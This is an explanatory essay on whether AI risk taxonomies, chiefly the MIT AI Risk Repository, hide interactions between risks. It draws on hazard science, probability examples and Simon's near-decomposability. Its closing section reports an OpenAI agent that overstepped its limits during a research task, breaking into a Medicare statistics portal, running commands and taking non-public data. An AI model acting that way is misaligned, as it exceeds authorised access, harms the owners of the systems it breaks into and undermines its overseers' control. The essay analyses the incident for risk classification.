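# Do AI risk taxonomies hide the interactions between risks?

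## AI risk taxonomies and what it means for risks to interact

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the harms artificial intelligence might cause, or the causes of those harms, into categories. One category might cover cyberattacks, another job losses, and another AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Most of these taxonomies date from after 2020. Developers use them to decide what to test a model for, auditors use them to structure their checks, and regulators use them to define "risk" in law.

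Critics of AI risk taxonomies argue that real disasters seldom stay inside one category. In their view, someone who classifies cyberattacks, biological weapons and concentration of power (a few firms, states or people coming to control AI and the advantages it confers) separately may never ask how one could cause or worsen another. Defenders answer that a taxonomy is a starting point and that nobody offered it as a causal model.

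### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is an attempt to gather the competing schemes in one place. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the first public version came out in August 2024 and had about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks. The project has issued three larger versions since. One of these, described by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues in *The AI Risk Repository* (*Patterns*, 2026), has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

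Slattery and colleagues built their collection mainly because people use the same terms for different risks. "Privacy" can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or it can mean freedom from government surveillance, so two people who use the word may be worried about different things. They also worried that individual frameworks leave out many risks. The average framework in the collection covers only 8 of the 24 kinds of risk the team identified; the widest covers 20 and the narrowest 1. A company that plans its safeguards from a single framework can therefore miss most of the field without noticing. Slattery and colleagues suggest that design teams use all 24 as a checklist, and a plain list is enough for that purpose.

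The Repository sorts its risks in two ways. A causal taxonomy records the origin of each risk: whether a human or an AI system brings it about, whether on purpose, and whether before or after the system goes into use. (42% of the coded risks trace to AI systems and 38% to people.) "Causal" is a slightly misleading word here, since the scheme covers where a single risk comes from and has no place for what that risk then does to others. A domain taxonomy sorts by type of hazard or harm, into seven domains:

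- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into 24 subdomains. Cyber capability, biological weapons and concentrated power turn up in four of them.

| Subdomain | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Weaknesses in AI systems, their software tools and their hardware that attackers can exploit |
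| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | People using AI to write malware, to develop weapons (biological ones included) or to cause mass harm |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Power and resources collecting around those who own or can use powerful AI |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Systems whose abilities, such as cyber-offence or weapons design, could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or malfunction |

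The numbering follows the *Patterns* paper. The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons as 4.3.

The taxonomy places power two domains away from cyberattacks, which is the kind of separation critics have in mind. But putting two risks in the same category can hide a link between them just as well. Category 4.2 includes both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so anyone who gives it a single score rates both at once and has nowhere to record that one might affect the other.

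Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks". The interactions dropped out when the team copied each risk from its source into a spreadsheet. The columns they list are for the document's details and the risk's name, description and page number. None of these links one risk to another, so a causal claim in the original survives only if it is part of a description. Some causal claims do survive in this way. In the definition of subdomain 6.4, competitive dynamics, developers race each other and so become more likely to release unsafe systems, which links that subdomain to another.

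The causal taxonomy also has an "Other" option for who or what causes a risk, and 21% of coded risks fall under it. "Other" covers both cases where a person and an AI system together produce a single risk and cases where the source was vague about the cause, and the 21% doesn't separate the two. Neither case involves one risk affecting another, such as cyberattacks worsening concentration of power, so the figure isn't a count of interacting risks. The team adds that existing taxonomies rarely theorised even the risks that people and AI systems produce together.

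Overlap, where one event fits two categories, is different from interaction, which requires two events, or at least two risks, with some relation between them. The seven domains are not mutually exclusive. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious actors, and the coders put each such risk where it fitted best. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who asked 272 experts to rate the Repository's 24 subdomains, concede that an AI system helping to synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both 4.2 and 7.2.

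Other taxonomists have tried to include the relations between risks. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, analyses six risks separately but acknowledges that real ones interact. For example, an AI race might end with an authoritarian regime launching an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) includes a category of "meta-risks", which do no damage by themselves but combine or pass on simpler risks. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sorts the hazards of people working with AI into six clusters and adds a diagram of what triggers and amplifies what. A taxonomy can therefore include links between risks, though a diagram of those links doesn't estimate how strong each one is.

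### Four kinds of interaction

Two risks interact when one, or the response to it, changes the probability or severity of the other. Natural hazard and climate researchers have studied interacting risks for longer than AI researchers have, and their examples are easier to picture.

One risk can trigger another, as when lightning starts a wildfire. A sequence in which each event triggers the next is called a cascade. *Hazard interactions and interaction networks (cascades) within multi-hazard methodologies* (Gill and Malamud, 2016) describes a tropical storm that triggers landslides. Some of the landslides dam rivers and worsen the flooding, which erodes slopes and causes more landslides.

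A risk can also amplify another without triggering it. A wildfire, for example, makes later landslides more likely. Amplification can increase severity too, as when volcanic ash blocks drains and an ordinary storm causes a worse flood. Gill and Malamud treat triggering and raised probability as the ends of a continuum. A trigger pushes a system past a threshold, while an amplifier only moves it closer. An earthquake does both when it brings down some slopes within days and weakens others for months or years.

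Two risks can also rise together because of a common cause, without either causing the other. In the European heatwave of 2018, which Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021) discuss in *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, low rivers restricted shipping, and nuclear plants shut down for lack of cooling water. Calling this an interaction stretches the definition, since neither problem changed the other, but anyone who heard about the shipping restrictions had good reason to worry about the power supply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about AI: systems that share a model or infrastructure can fail simultaneously without one failure causing the next. Cutting the connection between two systems stops one failure from triggering another, but it doesn't help against a fault that both systems already contain.

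Finally, a remedy for one risk can raise another, which is called a risk trade-off. For example, growing crops for bioenergy can cut greenhouse gas emissions but increase hunger where those crops displace food crops. Simpson and colleagues criticize assessors for often leaving responses to risks out of the analysis, even though a response is sometimes the main factor in how a risk turns out.

Interactions can also reduce harm. The 2018 drought that hurt harvests in northern and central Europe came with extra rain in the south, where better crops partly made up for the loss. An assessor who ignores interactions can therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger.

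### What dependence does to the numbers

Suppose a town faces a 10% chance of a serious flood next year and a 10% chance of a long blackout. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 10% of 10%, or 1%. The chance of at least one is 10% plus 10%, minus the 1% counted twice, or 19%.

Now suppose that a flood brings a 50% chance of a blackout, while the overall chance of a blackout stays at 10%. That 50% is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The chance of both rises to 5%, because half of all floods now come with a blackout, but the chance of at least one falls to 15%. The town has the same number of disasters over the long run, but they are concentrated in fewer years. Because the overall chance of a blackout is unchanged, the chance in a year without a flood has to drop from 10% to about 5.6%.

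Dependence between the two disasters can therefore make a year with both five times as likely, while also making a year with neither more likely. Whether the town is better or worse off depends on how bad it is for both to happen in the same year.

Amplification, by contrast, raises the overall chance of a blackout. If a flood lifts it to 50% and the chance in a dry year stays at 10%, the overall chance rises to 14%, with 5 points coming from flood years and 9 from dry years.

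| | Flood | Blackout | Both | At least one | Disasters expected per 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 10% | 1% | 19% | 20 |
| Dependent, separate probabilities fixed | 10% | 10% | 5% | 15% | 20 |
| Flood amplifies blackout | 10% | 14% | 5% | 19% | 24 |

Which of the last two rows applies depends on what the original 10% for a blackout was based on. If it came from a long record of blackouts that includes flood years, it already reflects the effect of floods, and adding an amplification would count that effect twice. Gill and Malamud report a version of this argument from Marzocchi and colleagues about tsunamis. Most tsunamis follow earthquakes, so a long-run tsunami record already reflects the earthquakes, and the link between the two matters most for forecasts over hours or days. If the 10% instead came from someone considering only ageing power lines, it leaves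 out floods and is too low. With AI there is often no long record, and it can be hard to tell what an expert's estimate took into account.

The last column of the table shows why some people can reasonably ignore dependence between risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines total loss as the sum of the losses in each domain, in common units, over the same period and with no double counting. The expected total is then the sum of the expected losses, however the losses depend on each other, so the independent town and the dependent town have the same expected loss. Clustering matters when two disasters at once do more than twice as much harm as one, which they often do. In 2020, as Simpson and colleagues recount, people in India, Bangladesh, Fiji and the United States had to evacuate from floods and cyclones while under pandemic orders to keep apart or stay at home.

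Estimating two risks separately leaves open how likely they are to happen together. In the expert survey, Saeri and colleagues asked how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe (more than a million deaths, for instance, or over $100 billion in losses) by 2030 if nobody added new AI safeguards. The average answers were 21% for cyberattacks and weapons and 18% for power centralization. If those two catastrophes were independent, the chance of both would be about 4% and the chance of at least one about 35%. Without assuming independence, the same averages allow the chance of both to be anywhere from zero to 18%, and the chance of at least one to be anywhere from 21% to 39%.

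The range is much wider across the whole list. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of 10% or more. If those 18 are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 is at least 85%. If they coincide as much as possible, so that the others happen only when the most likely one does, the chance is about 22%, the experts' average for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues warn against the 85% figure because they never asked for the joint probability and think the catastrophes are likely correlated. The estimates are also hard to combine because one AI-assisted bioweapon attack could count under two headings. And each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so the two averages in a pair may come from largely different people.

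### How many links there are

Filling the gap would take a lot of work, because 24 subdomains make 276 pairs (24 × 23 ÷ 2). Direction matters when one risk triggers or amplifies another, since a flood that causes a blackout differs from a blackout that causes a flood. Counting both directions gives 552 possible links. There are also 2,024 sets of three, and a table of pairs wouldn't fully describe them. Chin's scenario, for example, needs the race, the authoritarian regime and the cyberattack together, but the table would show only its separate steps. Most existing frameworks would be little help as a starting point, because one that covers the average 8 subdomains includes both risks in only 28 of the 276 pairs.

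Many of the possible links between AI risks are probably empty or trivial. Gill and Malamud compared 21 natural hazards in a grid of 441 pairings, including each hazard with itself, and found 90 possible interactions, about one in five. The same rate among AI risks would give roughly 110 links, but there is no particular reason to expect it. AI risk categories are much broader and vaguer than "landslide" or "hailstorm", and Gill and Malamud could draw on a long literature of actual events.

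Someone also has to estimate the links between risks. Saeri and colleagues kept to 24 categories partly because finer ones would have overburdened the experts over three rounds of questions. Estimating one probability for each risk takes 24 answers. Estimating one conditional probability for each directed link would take another 552, and interactions among three risks would require still more.

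## The case for assessing risks one at a time

Defenders of separate assessment can start from that arithmetic. Each of the 24 assessments is useful even if nobody ever studies how the risks interact. On this view, one person who understands cyberattacks and another who understands pathogens will do more good than two people who have studied the connection but know neither subject well.

### What people do with a list

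The simplest use of a list is to stop people forgetting things. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) wrote the catalogue in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* for teams that build general-purpose AI. They meant it as a checklist for the stage of safety engineering at which a team tries to identify every possible source of harm. They assume that fallible people will overlook less if they have a list. They say the catalogue is incomplete and call it a starting point.

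A plain list can also reveal gaps in other lists, including how rarely they cover interacting AI systems. After Slattery and colleagues sorted their 74 frameworks into the same subdomains, they could see that only 7% covered multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, and only 3% covered the welfare of AI systems. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, recommends the Repository especially for finding such neglected risks.

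Someone can also be made responsible for a named risk. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators use training requirements for risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for risks that come from AI systems. They also suggest that organizations document what they do about each relevant subdomain. It is harder to say who should be responsible for a link between two subdomains.

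Assessing risks one at a time lets specialists test the risk they are responsible for. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) follows one risk, the leaking of personal data, from its entry in the taxonomy to a grade. A tester puts an email address into a model's context and then tries to get the model to reveal it. GPT-4-0314, an old OpenAI model, revealed the address in 0% of trials when given no examples of a model disclosing such data, in 51% after one example, and in 84% after three. The auditors convert each rate into a severity score and grade the model on the worst one, which here gives an E, the lowest grade. Averaging the three rates would give 45% and hide that the model reliably refused only when it was given no examples.

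The auditors are stricter about personal data that a model has memorised from its training, where the top severity score starts at a 30% leak rate instead of 60%, because the user doesn't know the data is exposed. Drawing that distinction takes knowledge of privacy. The evidence is limited because the leak rates come from a published benchmark, the auditors call their thresholds a first pass, and they work for the firm that sells the method. Still, it is hard to see how to run an equivalent test of a claim like "privacy leaks make fraud worse".

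*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) argues that quantitative risk assessment for AI requires a valid taxonomy of risk scenarios. The paper acknowledges that threats are not isolated and that failures of human oversight can damage cybersecurity. But it argues for defining the categories before studying the links between them, because a probability can only be assigned to a defined event.

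### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

None of this shows that separate assessments would be accurate. The best argument that they could be comes from outside the AI risk literature, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) by the economist and early AI researcher Herbert Simon.

Simon imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

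He then writes the building as a table, with each entry giving the rate at which heat flows from one cubicle to another per degree of temperature difference. If cubicles in the same room are listed together, all the large entries fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε. Simon calls such a system "nearly decomposable". Its parts behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each part depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough.

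ε has to be small enough that the cubicles settle well before the rooms noticeably affect each other. Suppose the temperature gap between neighbouring cubicles halves every hour and the gap between two rooms halves every 100 hours. After five hours, the cubicle gap is down to 3% of its starting value while the room gap is still at 97%, so treating the rooms as sealed gives an error of about 3%. After 300 hours, the room gap is down to 13%, and treating the rooms as sealed would be badly wrong. If the room gap instead halves every two hours, it falls to 18% in the first five hours, and the rooms affect each other before the cubicles have settled.

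The links between parts must therefore be much weaker than the links within them. Having few links between parts isn't enough if those few are strong.

Simon thought such systems were "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems but common in nature. He explained this with a story about two watchmakers who are often interrupted. One builds stable subassemblies and loses only a few pieces each time. The other has to start the whole watch again. If the chance of interruption is 1% at each piece, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long. Most complex things therefore have time to form only if they grow out of stable parts. A later blog post, *Simon on complexity* (2013), calls his account of social life significantly incomplete compared with newer work on complex adaptive systems, whose parts keep adjusting to one another.

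### Whether AI risks meet the condition

The Repository has no numbers to put in Simon's table, so nobody can simply check whether its categories are insulated from each other as his were. There is reason to doubt it, because Simon drew his boundaries where the insulation was, while taxonomists mostly draw theirs by subject. Cyberattacks and biological weapons share subdomain 4.2 because both involve people misusing AI, and we can't infer from that how strongly one affects the other.

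A bigger problem is that one model can provide many capabilities. Slattery and colleagues list weapons development, cyber-offence, persuasion, political strategy and AI development together in their definition of subdomain 7.2. A developer who releases a better model may raise the risk in several categories at once.

Simon faced a similar problem in economics. The price of most goods depends strongly on only a few other prices, but consumption has strong links to almost every industry. He gave consumption a special role and kept the rest of the scheme. Defenders of separate assessment can treat capability the same way.

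Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next generation of models is highly capable. If it is, a cyber catastrophe and a biological catastrophe each have a 30% chance; if it isn't, each has a 5% chance. Two specialists working separately would each correctly put the overall chance of their own catastrophe at 10%. Multiplying those answers gives a 1% chance of both, but the true figure is 2%:

(20% × 30% × 30%) + (80% × 5% × 5%) = 1.8% + 0.2% = 2%

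If the two specialists instead give one answer for highly capable models and another for the rest, anyone can combine their answers correctly. The specialists need to agree on what the models can do, but neither has to learn the other's field.

This works only when the risks share a common cause and neither catastrophe affects the other. Where one risk triggers or amplifies another, defenders of separate assessment have to rely on Simon's point about the short run. A test before a model's release might cover the next few months, while power probably concentrates over years, so a biosecurity team can reasonably treat the distribution of power as fixed. For a longer forecast, the team might need only a rough measure of how concentrated power has become. This argument seems fairly persuasive for power, but it is much less persuasive for cyberattacks, which can do their damage in hours.

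Some risks may suit separate treatment better than others. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin classifies four catastrophic risks as linear: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-offence; sudden loss of control over AI; and environmental damage. Chin classifies gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict as non-linear. The paper recommends traditional risk management for linear risks and methods designed for whole systems for non-linear ones. But "linear" describes the route from hazard to harm within a single risk, so a cyberattack can be linear and still help to start a war.

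### Putting links into a taxonomy

Many defenders would say that a taxonomy can cover links as well as categories, because some categories already describe relations. The Repository's subdomain 7.6, multi-agent risks, includes collusion between AI systems and failures that cascade through them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* has categories for harmful coalitions, such as echo chambers, and for the mismanagement of shared resources.

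These examples support the defenders less than they seem to, because they describe relations between AI systems, whereas the critics are asking about relations between risks. Collusion between pricing programs is one risk, however many programs take part. Competitive dynamics (subdomain 6.4) is a better example for the defenders, because its definition links one risk to another.

Another proposal is to list causes and harms separately. Gipiškis and colleagues define a risk source as something that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, so it comes before harm in the causal chain. They criticize the Repository's domains for mixing the two, since "AI system safety, failures and limitations" is as much a cause as an effect. They use one taxonomy for harms and another for the dimensions of risk sources. An analyst can then draw arrows from sources to harms, and a common cause appears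 as a source with several arrows. They also note that some safety measures are sources of risk, so the scheme can include risk trade-offs.

One of their dimensions separates isolated failures from system failures, in which parts that each work as intended produce harm together. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when interactions between trading algorithms helped cause a brief stock market collapse. The two-list approach is weak because a harm can also be a source. Cyberattacks are on their list of harms, so an analyst who thinks they lead to another harm would have to enter them twice or draw an arrow from one harm to the other.

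Chin instead adds a pathway to each category, from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI tool for biological design, the event is someone using it to design, produce and release a pathogen, and the consequences are illness and death. Writing out the steps shows where a safeguard could go, either early, to limit what the tool can do, or late, to limit the pandemic. Chin draws a separate flowchart for each of the six risks, but someone else could look for steps that two flowcharts share.

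*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) comes closest to turning a taxonomy into a causal model, in which the taxonomy's entries become the nodes. Assessors start from categories of "aspects" of an AI system, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (roughly, what its tools and access allow it to do) and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors ask how the aspects interact and whether any of them is a bottleneck. They then trace causes forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible.

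Software can also store relations, but this is useful only once someone has worked out what the relations are. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, built a machine-readable vocabulary that connects uses of AI to their risks. They point out that an earlier "ontology" of AI has 444 concepts and no relations between them.

### The objection that everything is connected

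People who want assessors to study links between risks have to say which links, because a minister or a safety team can't act on the claim that everything is connected, even if it is true.

Writers on global affairs have already had this argument about the word "polycrisis". According to *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024), the theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined it more than two decades ago to describe the world's interconnected problems, and it became popular after the World Economic Forum's January 2023 meeting in Davos. The historian Niall Ferguson dismissed it as "just history happening" (quoted in Charbonneau and Giguère, 2025, *The polycrisis and the uncertainty possibility space*). Unpopular Front's *Have you heard about "the polycrisis," yet?* compares it to a fancy way of saying "lotta stuff going on". *The polycrisis paradox* accepts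 that crises amplify each other but objects that the frame "confuses and paralyses" people who need to act.

Other critics think the word "polycrisis" does harm. Strategy of Refusal's *The Mirage of Polycrisis* argues from the left that the term substitutes a mass of data for an explanation of how society is structured. The Institute of Development Studies warns that it "can be dangerous" to believe that understanding connections leads to better responses. It criticizes the World Economic Forum's map of linked risks and the top-down management such a map encourages.

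Lawrence and colleagues agree that people use the word too loosely, and that not every crisis has a significant connection to every other. They reserve it for crises with causal links between them. In their model, a crisis begins when a sudden trigger hits a system that slow stresses have already weakened. Before the financial crisis of 2008, for example, banks had become entangled through opaque securities based on overvalued housing, and the collapse of Lehman Brothers was the trigger. Crises in different systems can then join up through:

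- common stresses, as when an ageing population strains both health services and the economy
- domino effects, as when government spending during the Covid-19 pandemic set off inflation
- feedbacks, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and this makes the pandemic worse

Decision-makers can use these distinctions. For example, extra hospital beds would weaken the feedback between a pandemic and a failing health service, but they wouldn't help an economy that is short of workers. Lawrence and colleagues also criticise the Forum's maps because the links come from surveys of business leaders and show only which risks people expect to occur together, not whether one causes another.

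Charbonneau and Giguère sympathise with this programme but doubt that it will be easy to use. They argue that tracking all the mechanisms is hard, and that turning them into advice for policymakers may be harder. More recently, Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New study ahead of Davos* (2026) describes a study in which fifty research experts were interviewed and broadly agreed that polycrisis is more than a buzzword, though its authors warn that careless use could make it a cliché. This agreement is not evidence that the idea has improved anyone's decisions. The objection is a good one against vague talk of connections, but it is much weaker once someone names a mechanism and a measure that would interrupt it.

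### What the view concedes and what would refute it

A careful defender of separate assessment concedes that separate probabilities don't reveal the chance of two disasters happening together, that specialists have to share what they know about model capabilities, and that the method gets worse as the forecast gets longer. Simon himself noticed that people tend to lose the relations between details in different parts of an outline, because an outline has no place for them. He also left open how far the world looks neatly divided only because we fail to notice the parts that aren't. Someone who has always worked from a taxonomy and finds few links between its categories has the same reason to suspect that they have missed some.

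The defender still claims that specialists who share information about capabilities will get nearly the right answer over the period their assessment covers. One example of a cyberattack worsening a biological risk wouldn't refute this, because near-decomposability allows for weak links between categories. The claim would fail if those links were about as strong and as fast as links within categories, even with model capability held fixed. One could test this by having two equally skilled teams assess the same models, one category by category and the other jointly. If the joint team regularly chose different safeguards, and those safeguards prevented more harm for the same money, separate assessment would have failed by its defenders' own standard.

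## The case that separate categories mislead

Critics of separate categories mostly start by arguing that the categories obscure how harms are caused. A category usually names the last step in a harm and leaves out the earlier steps, where it might have been easier to intervene.

### Structural risk

By 2019, people usually divided AI risk into misuse, meaning harm from people using AI unethically, and accidents, meaning harm from AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both labels identify only the last step in a causal chain.

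One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Someone who classifies this crash as an "accident" will probably try to fix it with a better vision system.

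Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the label people give a harm suggests a remedy. Calling it "misuse" suggests restricting access or punishing culprits, while calling it an "accident" suggests making engineers more careful. Both remedies change how one person or team behaves. But in many situations the risk would stay about the same if any one person or team behaved differently, because others face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore think people should also look at the environment and the incentives, which they call structure. They compare this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, whatever set it off.

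AI can also change the structure itself. If AI made it possible to track missile submarines, a state that relied on its submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing them. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even though no AI system malfunctioned or was misused. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

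The premise about one person's behaviour is the most questionable. An engineer who left the brake on would have prevented that crash, so the claim has to be about how many crashes happen across companies under similar pressure. The criticism also applies less to a scheme with 24 subdomains than to a two-way split. The MIT Repository has a subdomain for competitive dynamics, so a coder could at least record the Uber engineers' worries there, though under a different heading from the crash.

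*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) goes further and argues that most AI risks have underlying structural causes. Its main premise is that AI systems become part of societies that adapt to them, so their effects spread indirectly and often feed back to their source. A company that releases an unsafe model too early may directly cause an accident. The release may also strengthen cyberattackers relative to defenders, which raises tension between states. Someone assessing accidents would see only the direct effect.

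Kilian concludes that these dynamics are a more pressing danger to international security than bad actors and accidents. Supporting that ranking would require an estimate of how often the indirect routes matter, and Kilian concedes that direct links between technological progress and conflict are tenuous.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that the organizations that build AI face the same structural pressures towards failure, however capable their systems become. But all three cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organizations under the same pressures avoid one.

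### Accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that social risks such as misinformation, surveillance and job losses can add up to an existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Kasirzadeh therefore objects to the way people often separate the two.

On the usual "decisive" view, an existential catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" view, smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. This requires three things to be true:

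- Economic, political and military systems depend on each other, so damage in one spreads to the rest.
- AI keeps disrupting these systems faster than they recover.
- Past some threshold, even a modest shock sets off a cascade.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which five groups of social risk have worsened together: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilization, and infringement of rights. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, private labs with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

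Separate assessment could miss this, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and can repair up to 6 points of damage a year. Each of the five groups does 2 points of damage a year. Five specialists, each studying one group, would all correctly report that the society can repair three times the damage their group does. But together the five groups do 10 points of damage a year, 4 more than the society can repair. After 15 years it has 40 points left, and a shock of 50 points, which it would have survived at the start, destroys it. The groups interact because they all use up the same capacity for repair, even if none of them causes another.

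The outcome depends on the repair rate. If the society could repair 10 points a year, its resilience would never fall. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes a trend towards fragility, and leaves the location of the threshold to other work. The scenario therefore describes a possible route but doesn't show that it is likely. Defenders of separate assessment could also reply that the five specialists only need to share a measure of remaining resilience, just as they might share an estimate of what models can do. But a society's resilience is much harder to test than a model's capabilities.

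### AI's effect on existing risks

In August 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a broader version of the critics' case, Angela Kellett's *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk*. Kellett argues that AI is more than a new category of risk because it "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". The essay follows an 18-month project with the Future of Life Institute, for which the Federation held roundtables on nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. Kellett's premises are that AI is a general-purpose capability and is entering all of these fields at once.

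Those premises support only part of the conclusion. If AI makes several fields more dangerous at once, it is a common cause, which specialists can allow for by sharing what they know about it. To show that AI changes how the risks interact, Kellett would need a case where AI makes, say, a cyberattack more likely to lead to a nuclear war, and he doesn't work through one in his brief essay. Zwetsloot and Dafoe come closer. They worry that if AI favours attackers over defenders in cyber operations, states will feel more pressure to break into each other's networks before a crisis and to escalate quickly once it starts.

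### Four ways to lose information

These critics object to quite different things. A taxonomy can lose information in at least four ways, and each needs its own repair.

A coder who can give the Uber crash only one label must leave out either the technical failure or the commercial pressure. Allowing several labels fixes this.

A coder can give an event every label that fits and still have nowhere to record that one problem led to another. Fixing this requires causal links between entries, or at least a column to record them.

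**Causes and effects in one list.** Systems safety engineers separate losses from hazards, which *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) defines as conditions that can lead to a bad outcome but haven't yet done so. Writers on AI often mix the two, partly because "risk" has several meanings. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four: an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. "AI takeover" is a risk in the first sense and "insufficient testing" in the second. Someone who adds up the entries in a list containing both may count the same harm twice. Keeping separate lists, as Gipiškis and colleagues do, avoids this.

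A category that combines different risks can hide how they interact. The 552 possible directed links between the Repository's subdomains have no place for a cyberattack that worsens a biological risk, because both risks belong to subdomain 4.2 and the links only connect different subdomains. A single score for the subdomain can also stay flat while one risk rises and the other falls. Splitting the subdomain would fix both problems.

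Using fewer, broader categories therefore doesn't solve the critics' problem. Separate categories hide a link between two risks only if nobody records it, and merging the risks into one category makes the link impossible to record.

### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the online Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the government agency responsible for the country's Medicare health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

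OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a similar assessment "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026) but called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said the unauthorised access had happened during internal training and evaluation.

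After a review of billions of past runs, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

At least five of the subdomains that Slattery and colleagues define could plausibly apply.

| Subdomain | What a coder would capture | What the coder would lose |
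|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | The agent took non-public data from a health agency | OpenAI found no evidence of access to personal records |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | The agent broke into a government server | Nobody had set out to attack it |
| 6.5 Governance failure | OpenAI took 83 days to notify the agency | The delay came after the breach, so it can't have caused it |
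| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | The agent did something OpenAI hadn't authorised | OpenAI ran the agent without the usual safeguards |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | The agent could find and exploit a flaw in a server | The flaw was in the government's server |

The most obvious label, subdomain 4.2, is an awkward fit because it covers people who use AI to attack, and nobody was doing that. Subdomain 2.2, on security vulnerabilities, doesn't fit either, because it covers flaws in AI systems and the flaw here was in a government website.

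The Repository's causal taxonomy also fits this incident poorly. A coder would enter an AI system as the cause and "pre-deployment" as the timing, since OpenAI hadn't released the agent. A regulator who searched only for harms from released products would then miss a breach of a live government server. Intent is harder to code, because the agent was trying to get the data but OpenAI wasn't trying to break in. Slattery and colleagues changed "Actor" to "Entity" while designing the scheme, after an expert objected that "Actor" might cause confusion between AI agents and AI tools, but the change doesn't settle whose intention counts.

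Most of this is overlap, with several labels describing one event. But the case does contain one fairly clear interaction. Slow disclosure raised the risk of a second attack, because the flaw stayed open for almost three months and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it.

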